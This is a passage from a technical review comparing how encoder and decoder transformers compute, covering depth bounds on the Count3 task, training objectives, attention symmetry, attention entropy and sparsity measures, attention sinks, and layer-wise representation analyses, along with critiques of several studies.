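$$\text{Count3}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\big|\{(i,j)\in[n]^2 : x_i+x_j+x_n\equiv 0 \ (\mathrm{mod}\ n)\}\big| \ (\mathrm{mod}\ n)$$

In words, the model counts the ordered pairs of numbers that, added to the last number, give a multiple of $n$, then outputs the remainder when that count is divided by $n$. For the sequence 2, 1, 1, the divisor is 3 and the last number is 1, so the pair must add up to 2, 5, 8 and so on. Only 1+1 works. Either 1 can fill either place, which gives four ordered pairs, and dividing 4 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. Appending this remainder makes the sequence 2, 1, 1, 1. The divisor is now 4, so the pair must add up to 3, 7 and so on. The 2 can go with any of the three 1s in either order, which gives six pairs and a remainder of 2.

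The divisor changes at every step, so a table of remainders from the previous step is no longer any use. There are two obvious ways to do the task:

- Check all $n^2$ pairs, which needs hardly any memory.
- Make a table of how often each remainder occurs and look up the partners of each number. This takes about $n$ steps, but also about $n$ memory cells that are specific to the current $n$.

Ewer and colleagues conjecture that every method needs either time proportional to $n^2$ after the last number arrives or memory proportional to $n$ for values specific to $n$. A decoder with $L$ layers and vectors of length $D$ does work proportional to $nLD$ on its last token. If it uses the extra time, $nLD$ must grow like $n^2$, so with $D$ fixed, $L$ must grow in proportion to $n$. If it uses the extra memory, it needs a new table at each position and can't overwrite the old ones, because its earlier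 vectors are fixed. The tables need about $1+2+\dots+n$ cells, or roughly $n^2/2$, and the decoder's storage is proportional to $nLD$, so $L$ must again grow in proportion to $n$. An encoder can discard the old table because it re-reads the text, and Ewer and colleagues prove that it needs only a fixed number of layers and a fixed vector length.

The result for decoders depends on the conjecture, which the paper does not prove. The paper's main evidence for it is that the two methods above obey it. The result also applies only when the decoder must answer correctly at every length up to $n$ in a single pass. A decoder can do the task if it first writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to $n$.

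The experiments used sequences of 64 integers, with the first 16 chosen at random and the rest generated by the Count3 rule. Small decoders learned something about the distribution of the numbers but failed at the task, while the encoder reached near-perfect accuracy. A decoder with a prefix mask over the first 16 numbers also failed. BERT learned the task when fine-tuned to re-read the sequence. The much larger decoders Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o struggled after fine-tuning, even when the prompt included code for the pair-checking method.

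Ewer and colleagues conclude that no decoder of any size can learn the task efficiently, which goes further than their proof. The proof covers how depth must grow as sequences get longer, but not how many layers a sequence of 64 numbers requires. A model may also fail to learn something that it could compute with the right weights.

The control task has a constant divisor of 128, uses the first number in place of the last, and requires the model only to decide whether a suitable pair exists. Six-layer encoders and decoders both got more than 99% of whole sequences right, so decoders can handle relations among three numbers when they can reuse earlier work. But because the control differs from the main task in three ways, any of the three might have been what made the main task hard for decoders.

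The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. After training on the same web pages with the same objective, the encoder had a validation perplexity of 103.8 and the decoder 110.0. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The encoder also does far more computation per prediction.

### What the training objective changes

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Look Ahead or Look Around?*, instead compare two training objectives, next-token prediction and masked prediction. They want to explain why, among models of similar size, those trained with masked prediction did better on GLUE (80.5 against 72.8) but worse at predicting a collection of Wikipedia articles (a perplexity of 34.1 against 22.8).

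For classification, Zhang and colleagues replace the usual training loss with a simpler one that they can analyse exactly. Training with this loss amounts to compressing a huge table into short feature vectors. The table has a row for every context and a column for every target token, and each entry is the probability of that combination. They then freeze the model, add a linear classifier and derive an upper limit on its error. The limit depends on the table's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate patterns. It is lower when the patterns left out of the feature vectors are weak. This happens when contexts share many targets, which pull the features of similar texts together.

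Masked training should lead to more sharing, because a blank can fall anywhere, while a prefix of a given length always has its target in the next position. Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect for an artificial dataset with $r$ classes and texts of $s$ tokens. The largest $r$ singular values are 1 under both objectives. The next $r(s-1)$ are also 1 for next-token prediction, but for masked prediction they are

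$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-\rho)}{s\rho\,(s-1)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of masked tokens. With 20 tokens and 15% masked, this is about 0.55. The dataset exaggerates the contrast, though. Each position has its own vocabulary, so prefixes of different lengths can never share a target. In English, "the" can follow a prefix of almost any length.

They attribute the masked models' weakness at generation to a mismatch in length. BERT-style training always leaves about 85% of a text visible, but a model that writes from scratch begins with only a few tokens. For a simplified form of attention without the softmax, they derive an upper limit on the masked model's error. It includes a penalty that grows with

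$$w_k=(s(1-\rho))^3-(k-1)^3$$

where $k-1$ is the number of tokens the model has to go on. In the 20-token example, $w_k$ is 0 with 17 visible tokens and 4,788 with 5. The limit for next-token prediction has no such penalty. However, a higher upper limit doesn't prove a higher error, because the actual error may be far below it.

The experiments partly support both explanations. When Zhang and colleagues trained a left-to-right model to predict two upcoming tokens from the same prefix, its average GLUE score rose from 74.1 to 76.0. A masked model's perplexity on held-out text was 45.1 when they varied the share of masked tokens between 15% and 30%, compared with 59.6 at a constant 15% and 50.2 at a constant 30%. Neither change altered the direction of attention, so the objective probably explains some of what people attribute to architecture.

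The classification theory doesn't involve the attention mask, since the table contains only contexts and targets. It is also about how useful the features are, and two models could compute equally useful features in different ways.

### Symmetry and directionality in the weights

Training might also leave a mark on the attention weights. Before the softmax, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is proportional to $x_i^\top W_{qk}\,x_j$, where $W_{qk}$ is the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, show that when token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training changes $W_{qk}$ roughly by a multiple of $x_ix_j^\top$. If the model also predicts $j$ from $i$, the pair contributes

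$$\beta_{ij}\,x_ix_j^\top+\beta_{ji}\,x_jx_i^\top$$

Suppose "crane" is about as useful for predicting "wings" as "wings" is for predicting "crane". Then $\beta_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ji}$ are similar and the sum is nearly symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns hardly changes it. In next-token training, "crane" can help predict "wings" but not the reverse, so there is only one term and no pressure towards symmetry.

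The argument assumes that words are about equally useful to each other, which will often be false. Masked training also predicts only the masked tokens, so a pair contributes both terms only if both its tokens are masked. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates are symmetric in practice.

They also argue that next-token training makes a few columns of $W_{qk}$ much larger than the others, which they call directionality. They claim that training favours columns over rows because words that tend to come early serve as context more often than as targets. The proof is less convincing than the one for symmetry. In one step, they conclude that row sizes vary more than column sizes. The next step relies on a lemma that links more variation to more large values, which would favour rows instead of columns.

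To test both ideas on released models, they define two scores. Leaving out a constant factor in the first, these are

$$s=\frac{\|M_s\|^2-\|M_n\|^2}{\|M\|^2},\qquad d=\frac{\bar r-\bar c}{\bar r+\bar c}$$

Here $M$ is the query-key matrix, $M_s=(M+M^\top)/2$ is its symmetric part, $M_n=(M-M^\top)/2$ is its antisymmetric part, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The symmetry score $s$ is 1 for a symmetric matrix and close to 0 for a large random one. The terms $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ are the total sizes of the unusually large rows and columns, so the directionality score $d$ is negative when the column total is larger. Saponati and colleagues print $s$ with an extra factor of 2, which would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2 instead of the 1 they state. The factor doesn't affect the ranking of the models.

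| Model | Type | Symmetry (median across layers) | Directionality (median across layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | decoder | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.65 and 0.01 (listed twice) |
| Mistral 7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

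Encoders are generally more symmetric than decoders, but ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, is much closer to GPT-2 than to BERT, and BERT-tiny is more directional than any of the decoders in the study. Size and design must also matter. For example, Llama 2 has a symmetry score of 0.17 with 13 billion parameters but only 0.02 with 70 billion. Like Llama 3 and Mistral, the larger version shares each key among several query heads, which may contribute to the near-zero scores of all three.

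Saponati and colleagues also trained the same 12-layer network as an encoder and as a decoder on the same text. The encoder became more symmetric and the decoder more directional. This is better evidence than the survey of released models, although the mask and the objective still changed together. Encoders that started training with symmetric matrices reached a lower final loss in five of six comparisons, which suggests that symmetry helps them learn.

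Inferring a mechanism from these scores is hard because a layer's matrix is the sum of its heads' matrices. If one head attends from verbs to their subjects and another from subjects to their verbs, the sum can be symmetric even though neither head is. The scores also describe a model's weights rather than its behaviour on a particular task, so they can't show whether differences between architectures depend on the task.

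### Which tasks should differ most

The attention mask suggests that encoders and decoders should differ most on tasks that require later text to interpret or fill in an earlier position, and least on tasks where the earlier text is enough. For example, they should differ clearly when labelling the sense of "crane" at its own position, but not when guessing the word after "The crane lifted its", because then neither model has any later text to use. Kong and colleagues test this prediction by comparing a decoder's circuits before and after converting it to bidirectional attention.

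Count3 suggests another group of tasks. All the evidence comes before the answer, so it would count as a causal task by the entropy gap, but the last number changes how the model has to process the earlier ones. A question at the end of a long passage might have a similar effect. An encoder can process the passage in light of the question, while a decoder fixes its vectors for the passage before it reaches the question.

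Even if all the proofs are right, the prediction could be wrong for trained models. The proofs about Count3 and exact agreement concern what a model could compute with suitable weights, and training may never find or favor those weights. An encoder might learn to ignore later words on tasks where they rarely help, and then use the same algorithm as a decoder. A decoder might resolve "crane" with the same operations as an encoder, differing only in that it performs them at the position of "wings". And a decoder with 80 layers may have enough depth for every text it processes, even on a task where the required depth grows with length.

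## Surveys of activation statistics in released models

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi make the most direct claim that encoders and decoders process different kinds of task differently. They ran their twelve categories of prompt through BERT-Base and five decoders, recorded three summary statistics of the activations for each prompt, and concluded that the two architectures differ fundamentally in how they process cognitive tasks. Judging from their tables, most of the differences seem to come from prompt length, the number of attention heads and the scale of the activations.

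### The three measures

The first measure, final activation, is the average of the $N$ values in the last hidden layer:

$$A_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_L^{(i)}$$

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe this as a magnitude, but the formula keeps the signs, so values of +5 and −5 cancel out. A model with large activations can therefore score close to zero.

The second is attention entropy. If head $h$ of layer $l$ has attention weights $a_{ij}$, its entropy at token $i$ is $E_{lh}(i)=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the measure is

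$$H_{att}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_{lh}(i)$$

with $L$ layers and $H$ heads in each. This averages over layers and heads but adds up over tokens.

The third, maximum sparsity, is the share of a layer's values that lie within 0.01 of zero, taken from whichever layer has the largest share:

$$S_{max}=\max_{l}\frac{|\{h_l^{(i)}:|h_l^{(i)}|<0.01\}|}{|h_l|}$$

The values appear to come from the residual stream rather than the feed-forward neurons. This matters because the number of stream values near zero can change without changing the network's output, as in the rotation example.

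### One encoder and five decoders

On average, the encoder had an attention entropy of 125.58 and the decoders 77.47. Maximum sparsity was 0.039 for the encoder and 0.276 for the decoders. The decoders varied a lot around their averages. In the table below, the head counts come from the models' published configurations and the other figures from the study.

| Model | Parameters | Heads per layer | Attention entropy | Maximum sparsity | Final activation |
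|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (encoder) | 110M | 12 | 125.58 | 0.039 | −0.013 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 12 | 51.09 | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 464M | 16 | 69.24 | 0.422 | −0.073 |
| BLOOM-560M | 559M | 16 | 61.93 | 0.036 | −1.836 |
| Phi-1 | 1.4B | 32 | 98.63 | 0.238 | 0.001 |
| StableLM-3B | 3.6B | 32 | 106.43 | 0.616 | 0.005 |

BLOOM, a decoder, has lower sparsity than BERT, and StableLM, another decoder, has 17 times the sparsity of BLOOM. The decoders' average final activation of −0.315 is negative only because of BLOOM, since the other four average +0.065. BERT falls outside the decoders' range only on entropy. Even on entropy, a t-test of whether BERT could belong with the decoders gives a p-value of about 0.14, compared with about 0.43 for sparsity. Both tests treat the five decoders as a random sample, which they are not.

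More prompts wouldn't help with this, because BERT would still be the only encoder in the sample, and its training data or tokenizer could set it apart as easily as its mask.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their data as 144 combinations of task and model, but six models and twelve categories make 72 combinations, each with two prompts. They also count six mathematics entries among the ten highest entropies, but their table has five. The missing model is GPT-2. The six models' average for mathematics is 195.66, so given the other five values, GPT-2 must have scored about 124.6, just below the tenth entry at 130.91.

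Mathematics had by far the highest entropy of any category. Logical puzzles came next at 108.27, and scientific explanations were lowest at 47.03. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi take the mathematics result as confirmation that mathematical reasoning is computationally complex. Average sparsity barely varied by category, ranging from 0.223 to 0.251, about one-twentieth of the range between models.

### Entropy and prompt length

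Because the entropy formula adds up over tokens, longer prompts get higher scores. As in the example of "The bank was muddy", a head that attends equally to all visible tokens has an entropy of $\ln n$ at every position in an encoder. For position $i$ in a decoder, *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) gives a maximum of $\ln i$. The totals are therefore

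$$\text{encoder: } n\ln n \qquad\qquad \text{decoder: } \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln i=\ln(n!)$$

For a 10-token prompt, the score is 23.0 for the encoder and 15.1 for the decoder. For a 50-token prompt, the scores are 195.6 and 148.5. In both architectures, the score grows more than eightfold when the prompt is five times as long, although the head does the same thing at both lengths.

Most heads don't spread their attention perfectly evenly, but text length still affects how focused they are. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if a head's scores before the softmax all lie between $-B$ and $B$, its entropy over $n$ tokens is at least $\ln n-2B$, so the head can't stay equally focused as the text grows.

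The printed prompts are short, and their lengths predict the category scores well. If each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, which is roughly how BERT's tokenizer treats common words, the mathematics prompts average 11.5 tokens, the most of any category, and the science prompts average 4, the fewest. Across the twelve categories, average length and average entropy correlate at about 0.9, and still at almost 0.8 without mathematics. A measure of complexity would not need to follow the number of tokens so closely.

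BERT's individual scores point the same way, although they don't fit the published formula. BERT adds a special token at the start and end of every input, so the question about the train has 17 tokens and the equation has 10. The highest possible average for mathematics is therefore 35.6, but the study reports 217.35. The actual prompts may have been much longer than the printed ones, although they would need about 55 tokens each even if every head attended uniformly. It seems more likely that the code summed over heads instead of averaging, because among the decoders the average entropy rises with the number of heads: 51 with 12 heads, 62 and 69 with 16, and 99 and 106 with 32.

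Dividing BERT's scores by its 12 heads gives plausible values:

| Category | Tokens in the two prompts | Average if attention were uniform | BERT's score divided by 12 | Share of the uniform value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 17 and 10 | 35.6 | 18.1 | 51% |
| Emotional content | 10 and 10 | 23.0 | 12.3 | 53% |
| Technical code | 10 and 9 | 21.4 | 10.9 | 51% |

After adjusting for length, BERT's scores for the equation-solving and sadness prompts are almost identical. The study gives one more score for BERT, 181.77 for logical puzzles, which works out at 76%. However, both puzzle prompts are cut off in the published text, so their real length is uncertain. Three dots at the end of each would lower the figure to 51%.

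The same arithmetic accounts for most of the difference between BERT and GPT-2, the decoder closest to it in size. Both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so it doesn't matter here whether the code averaged or summed over heads. BERT's entropy is 2.46 times GPT-2's. If both models attended uniformly to the 24 printed prompts, and GPT-2's tokenizer split them in about the same way, BERT's entropy would be 2.3 times as high. GPT-2's causal mask would contribute a factor of about 1.6 and BERT's two special tokens a further 1.45. The token counts are approximate, but little of the gap is left for a difference in computation to explain.

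Other researchers avoid much of this problem by normalising. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides the entropy at each position by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens:

$$H_t^{norm}=\frac{H_t}{\ln N_t}$$

A head that attends uniformly then scores 1 at every position under either mask, except the first position in a decoder, which must be left out because its score would be zero divided by zero. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, similarly divides by the logarithm of the sequence length and averages over tokens to compare sequences of different lengths.

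Normalising corrects for the maximum possible entropy, but a head's score can still depend on text length. For example, a head that always divides its attention equally between the current token and the previous one has an entropy of $\ln 2$ at any length, so its normalised score is 0.30 with 10 visible tokens and 0.18 with 50. Using prompts of equal length is safer. When that is impossible, entropy can be restricted to the first 256 visible positions or to the $k$ largest weights, as *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also describes.

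The entropy also depends on when the heads are averaged. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention weights over heads before computing the entropy, whereas the formula used for BERT and the decoders computes the entropy for each head first. If one head attends only to the first token and another only to the second, each has an entropy of zero, but their averaged weights have an entropy of $\ln 2$. Scores from studies that average in different orders aren't comparable.

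### Attention sinks

Attention entropy also depends on how much attention a model gives to attention sinks, which are tokens that contribute very little. In decoders, the sink is usually the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that the last token of 4,096-token texts often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the bottom two layers.

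The causal mask helps to explain why the first token has this role. The first token can attend only to itself, so no other token ever updates its vector, while all later tokens can attend to it (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). This makes it a stable reference point. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested nearly every word-piece in the vocabularies of seven decoders. Over 98% produced extreme activations when placed first, whatever their meaning, but rarely did so elsewhere in the text.

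Sinks may be useful to the model. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too similar. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head can mix in very little from other tokens by putting most of its weight on an uninformative one.

BERT does something similar with different tokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, the special token that marks the end of a text. In one layer 8 head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. The researchers estimated from gradients that changing the attention to separators in layer 5 and above would have little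 effect on BERT's output. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their own function doesn't apply.

The sinks in BERT and in decoders may therefore do the same job in different places. They still affect entropy. Suppose a head attends uniformly to ten tokens, so that its entropy is 2.30. If it now gives half its attention to a sink and divides the rest equally among the other nine tokens, the entropy is

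$$\ln 2+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9\approx 1.79$$

and if it gives 90% to the sink, the entropy falls to 0.54. If what the head copies from the sink is close to zero, its output is still an average of the other nine tokens, only smaller. Larger output weights could make up for that. The assumption is fairly realistic, since *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors, from which a head's output comes, are much smaller than those of other tokens. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) likewise reports that weighting BERT's attention by the size of the vectors reduces the apparent attention to special tokens.

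Sink strength varies widely between decoders. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter decoder, changing one feature at a time. The sink ratio below measures how common strong attention to the first token is across heads.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU feed-forward blocks instead of SwiGLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
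| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 16 large heads instead of 32 smaller ones | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Switching between GELU and SwiGLU, two designs for the nonlinear step in a feed-forward block, changed the sink ratio by 23 percentage points but left the perplexity at 10.1. All the models in the table have a causal mask, so differences this large can arise without any change in reading direction. Equal perplexity doesn't prove that the two models use the same algorithm.

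*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that its measure of attention sinks tends to fall as inputs get longer. Normalising entropy doesn't remove the effect of the sink, so a two-word prompt and an eleven-word prompt could have different normalised entropies.

### What makes activations sparse

A fixed cut-off of 0.01 makes sparsity depend on the scale of the activations, which in many models is arbitrary. Most recent decoders normalise the residual stream at the entrance to each block. Sun and colleagues give the usual formula, RMSNorm, as

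$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. Making $h$ ten times smaller also makes $\|h\|$ ten times smaller, so the result is the same. Now suppose someone divides all the token embeddings, and everything the blocks add to the stream, by ten. Every block still receives the same input and the model makes the same predictions (ignoring a tiny constant that real implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). If the stream's values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the share within 0.01 of zero would rise from 8% to 68%. That is about as large as the range across the five decoders, and it involves no change in computation at all.

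Scale may also explain which models scored as dense. BERT and BLOOM have the lowest sparsity, and they are the only two of the six that apply a normalisation layer directly to their token embeddings. Normalisation usually brings values to a scale of around 1, where few fall within 0.01 of zero. The other four models pass on their embeddings unnormalised, and the values can be very small. Because the study takes the maximum over layers, a single early layer with small values can determine a model's score. This explanation is a guess, since Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not say which layer the maximum came from, but it would explain why BLOOM, a decoder, scored almost the same as BERT.

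An extreme activation can make the other values in a vector much smaller after normalisation. In a vector of length 4,096 with a single spike of 3,818, RMSNorm shrinks an ordinary value of 0.5 to about 0.008, which counts as near zero. How sparse a vector looks can therefore depend on whether the experimenter records it before or after normalisation.

When researchers measure sparsity in the feed-forward neurons instead, the activation function matters most. ReLU, the function in the original transformer, sets negative values to exactly zero, whereas SiLU and GELU, which many later models use, leave small negative values. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) points out that this makes it unclear whether such models are sparse at all, and any answer needs a cut-off. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter decoder on 100 billion tokens with different activation functions. Performance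 was similar, but sparsity was much higher with ReLU. Sparsity rose steadily as the function $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, went from SiLU ($\beta=1$) towards ReLU (very large $\beta$).

The amount of training data also affects sparsity. *Sparsing Law* (2024) found that more data made ReLU models sparser but SiLU models less sparse. If two models differ in both activation function and amount of training data, a difference in their sparsity is almost impossible to interpret.

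*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the activation function can change without changing the mechanism. It compared transformers with standard feed-forward blocks to transformers with mixtures of experts, which send each token to only some of several smaller blocks. The models were trained on tasks such as modular addition. With the feed-forward blocks removed, the mixture-of-experts models kept more of their accuracy, which suggests that their attention heads did more of the computation. The difference was almost the same for both activation functions tested, at 18.8 percentage points with SiLU and 18.7 with GELU. However, the models were very small and the tasks were artificial.

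None of the six models in the survey uses ReLU, so the activation function is probably not the main reason their scores differ, and scale is a more likely explanation.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a measure of sparsity that doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. They keep the largest values in a vector, by absolute size, until these make up a share $p$ of the total, and set the rest to zero. For the vector (5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and $p=0.9$, they would keep 5, 3 and 1 and remove the other two, a sparsity of 40%. The critical sparsity is the highest level they can reach before the model's performance drops by 1%. This is a better guide to what the model uses, because it tests how changing the activations affects the output.

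With this measure, larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, so size confounds a comparison between a 110-million-parameter encoder and a decoder 33 times as large. Critical sparsity also varied between tasks, but without a clear pattern.

Szatkowski and colleagues also compared a decoder, Llama 3.1 8B, with LLaDA-8B, a bidirectional masked diffusion model with nearly the same layout. LLaDA was sparser, the reverse of what Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report, but only slightly so on the three tasks that both models attempted. They call LLaDA's average sparsity across all its tasks (68% for the feed-forward neurons) substantially higher than Llama's, but the two averages come from different sets of tasks. The models also had different training data and objectives, so they aren't a matched pair. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that causal attention itself makes models sparse.

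Sparsity also doesn't translate directly into less computation. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that StableLM's sparsity of 0.616 could reduce computational overhead by up to 60%. But existing methods, which check that the values they skip don't matter, achieve speed-ups of only about 1.3 to 1.5 times, according to Szatkowski and colleagues.

### Whether the tables show an interaction

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report scores by architecture and category together, which a test for an interaction requires. Readers can recover some of them from the table of the ten highest entropies, which includes BERT's scores in four categories. Subtracting these from the category totals leaves the decoders' average.

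| Category | BERT | Average of the five decoders | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 217.4 | 191.3 | 26.0 | 1.1 |
| Technical code | 130.9 | 86.8 | 44.2 | 1.5 |
| Logical puzzles | 181.8 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 1.9 |
| Emotional content | 147.4 | 67.5 | 80.0 | 2.2 |
| All twelve categories | 125.6 | 77.5 | 48.1 | 1.6 |

BERT and the decoders are close together on mathematics and far apart on emotional content, whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Taken at face value, this is an architecture-by-task interaction, meaning that the gap between architectures depends on the task.

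There are several reasons to be cautious about this pattern. These four categories are visible only because BERT scored highly on them, so they may exaggerate the differences. Each score comes from two prompts, and the study doesn't report how much their results differed. Prompt length alone would also make the gap between BERT and the decoders vary by category, because BERT's two special tokens matter less in a longer prompt. With uniform attention and equal numbers of heads, BERT's score would be about 1.85 times a decoder's on the mathematics prompts and 2.2 times on the emotional ones. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, but tokenizers also differ in how they split numbers, which would mostly affect the mathematics scores. Without the token counts, it is impossible to tell whether the two effects together explain all of it.

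The difference in sparsity between BERT and the decoders hardly depends on the kind of task. In the study, the decoders' average is 0.23 to 0.25 higher than BERT's for mathematics, logical puzzles, code and language tasks alike.

Besides the lack of performance data, the only limit Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge is that they had just two samples for each combination of model and task. They recommend using larger samples and checking whether the activation patterns are related to the quality of the answers. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* compared four decoders using 215 prompts in 16 categories, about 13 per category, but still reports only broad trends across early, middle and late layers because of limited statistical power.

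## Layer-by-layer comparisons of internal representations

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi reduce each network to a few overall numbers, which can't show whether two models differ in their early layers, their late layers or throughout. Other researchers measure the vectors in the residual stream after every layer and plot the results against depth. These plots could show, for example, that two architectures develop the same information at different depths. The researchers didn't alter the models to make these plots, although some did in further experiments.

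### Anisotropy and intrinsic dimension

A set of vectors is anisotropic if it spreads out much further along some directions than along others. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, collect at least 4,096 token vectors from a layer, subtract their average, and compute

$$\text{anisotropy}=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the singular values of the resulting matrix, from largest to smallest. The score is the share of the total variance that lies along the widest direction. With variances of 8, 1 and 1 along three directions, it is 0.8. Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them by ten leaves it unchanged, so it avoids two of the problems with counting values near zero.

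On English Wikipedia text, anisotropy in the decoders followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers, while in the encoders it was more even across layers. However, the encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) had at most a few hundred million parameters, while the decoders had between 125 million and 13 billion. Size probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Razzhigaev and colleagues describe the bell shape as common to all the decoders they examined, including some about as small as BERT-base.

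Extreme activations could also produce the bell-shaped profile. If a batch contains 4,096 vectors of length 4,096, and the ordinary values are independent with a variance of 1, their squares add up to about 16.8 million and the anisotropy is about 0.001. A single value of 3,818, the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' baseline decoder, adds another 14.6 million and raises the anisotropy to about 0.46. In many decoders, such spikes appear after the first few layers and shrink again near the end. BERT normalises the stream after each block, which limits any value in a vector of length 768 to about 28 before a learned rescaling. If spikes are the cause, the profile reflects a few unusual tokens more than how decoders represent words in general. Recomputing the curves without those tokens would test this.

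Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the vectors lie, which may be far smaller than their length. Points on a curved sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even in a space with 768 dimensions. To estimate it, Razzhigaev and colleagues measure the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the vectors are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface,

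$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>m\right)=m^{-d}$$

The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, a quarter of those on a plane, and one in 1,024 in ten dimensions. The estimate is the dimension $d$ that best fits the observed distance ratios.

The decoders' intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose early in training and fell later. It was higher in TinyLlama-1.1B than in Bloom-1.1B, a decoder of the same size, both at its peak and at the end of training. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report a corresponding curve for encoders, so they compare the two architectures only on anisotropy. They also used only one kind of text, so they couldn't test whether the difference between architectures depends on the task.

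### Which layers are most useful

Differences in the shape of the vectors may have little effect on how useful they are. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares BERT-base with the decoder Pythia-410M and with Mamba-370M, a state-space model that reads from left to right and updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Three measures of representation quality changed markedly in the middle layers of Pythia and Mamba and stayed steadier in BERT. Mamba has no attention mask, so a causal mask can't be necessary for this pattern. The next-token training that Mamba and Pythia share could explain it, but so could model size, because BERT is much smaller than either.

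When the same study used vectors from each layer as inputs for the tasks in MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings, the architectures looked much more alike. Some middle layer beat the final layer on nearly every task, with average improvements of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. Part of this advantage is a selection effect, because the best of 23 layers will usually beat the remaining one even if all 24 are equally good, but an improvement of 16% is probably too large for selection alone to explain.

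The depth of the best layer also varies among decoders. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained linear classifiers on nine decoders for 24 text-classification tasks. The best layer was about 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and about 50% through Llama 3 and Gemma 3. All nine models have a causal mask, so a similar gap between one encoder and one decoder would be weak evidence that the mask caused it.

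Odonnat and colleagues also compared eight places within each layer, and the choice of place could reverse the result. In the smallest Llama 3 model, probing the residual stream at 60% depth gave accuracy 1.1 percentage points lower than probing it at the end. Probing the output of the normalisation step before the feed-forward block, also at 60% depth, gave accuracy 2.0 points higher than probing the residual stream at the end. The same problem affects comparisons with BERT, because its layer outputs are already normalised, unlike those of most recent decoders.

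Prompt length is also a problem for these comparisons. In *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) found that prompt length and added randomness in the input both affected their measures of representation quality at each layer.

### Three training objectives for one network

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), an early study, controlled for several of these differences by training transformers of the same design on the same text, each with one of three objectives: translation, next-token prediction or masked prediction. It then estimated the mutual information between each layer's vectors and the input tokens, which is how much knowing a vector reduces uncertainty about the token at that position.

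The training objectives require different information in the top layer. In next-token prediction, the model uses the top vector at each position to predict the following token, so information about the current token becomes less useful. In masked prediction, the model uses that vector to identify the token at the same position. A translation encoder's top layer only supplies information to the decoder and doesn't predict anything directly.

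The changes across layers matched what each model was trained to do. In the left-to-right model, information about the input faded towards the top layers while predictions of the next token formed. In the masked model, the vectors first gained information about context and partly lost the token's identity, then recovered it in the top layers. The translation encoder kept most of the information about the token throughout.

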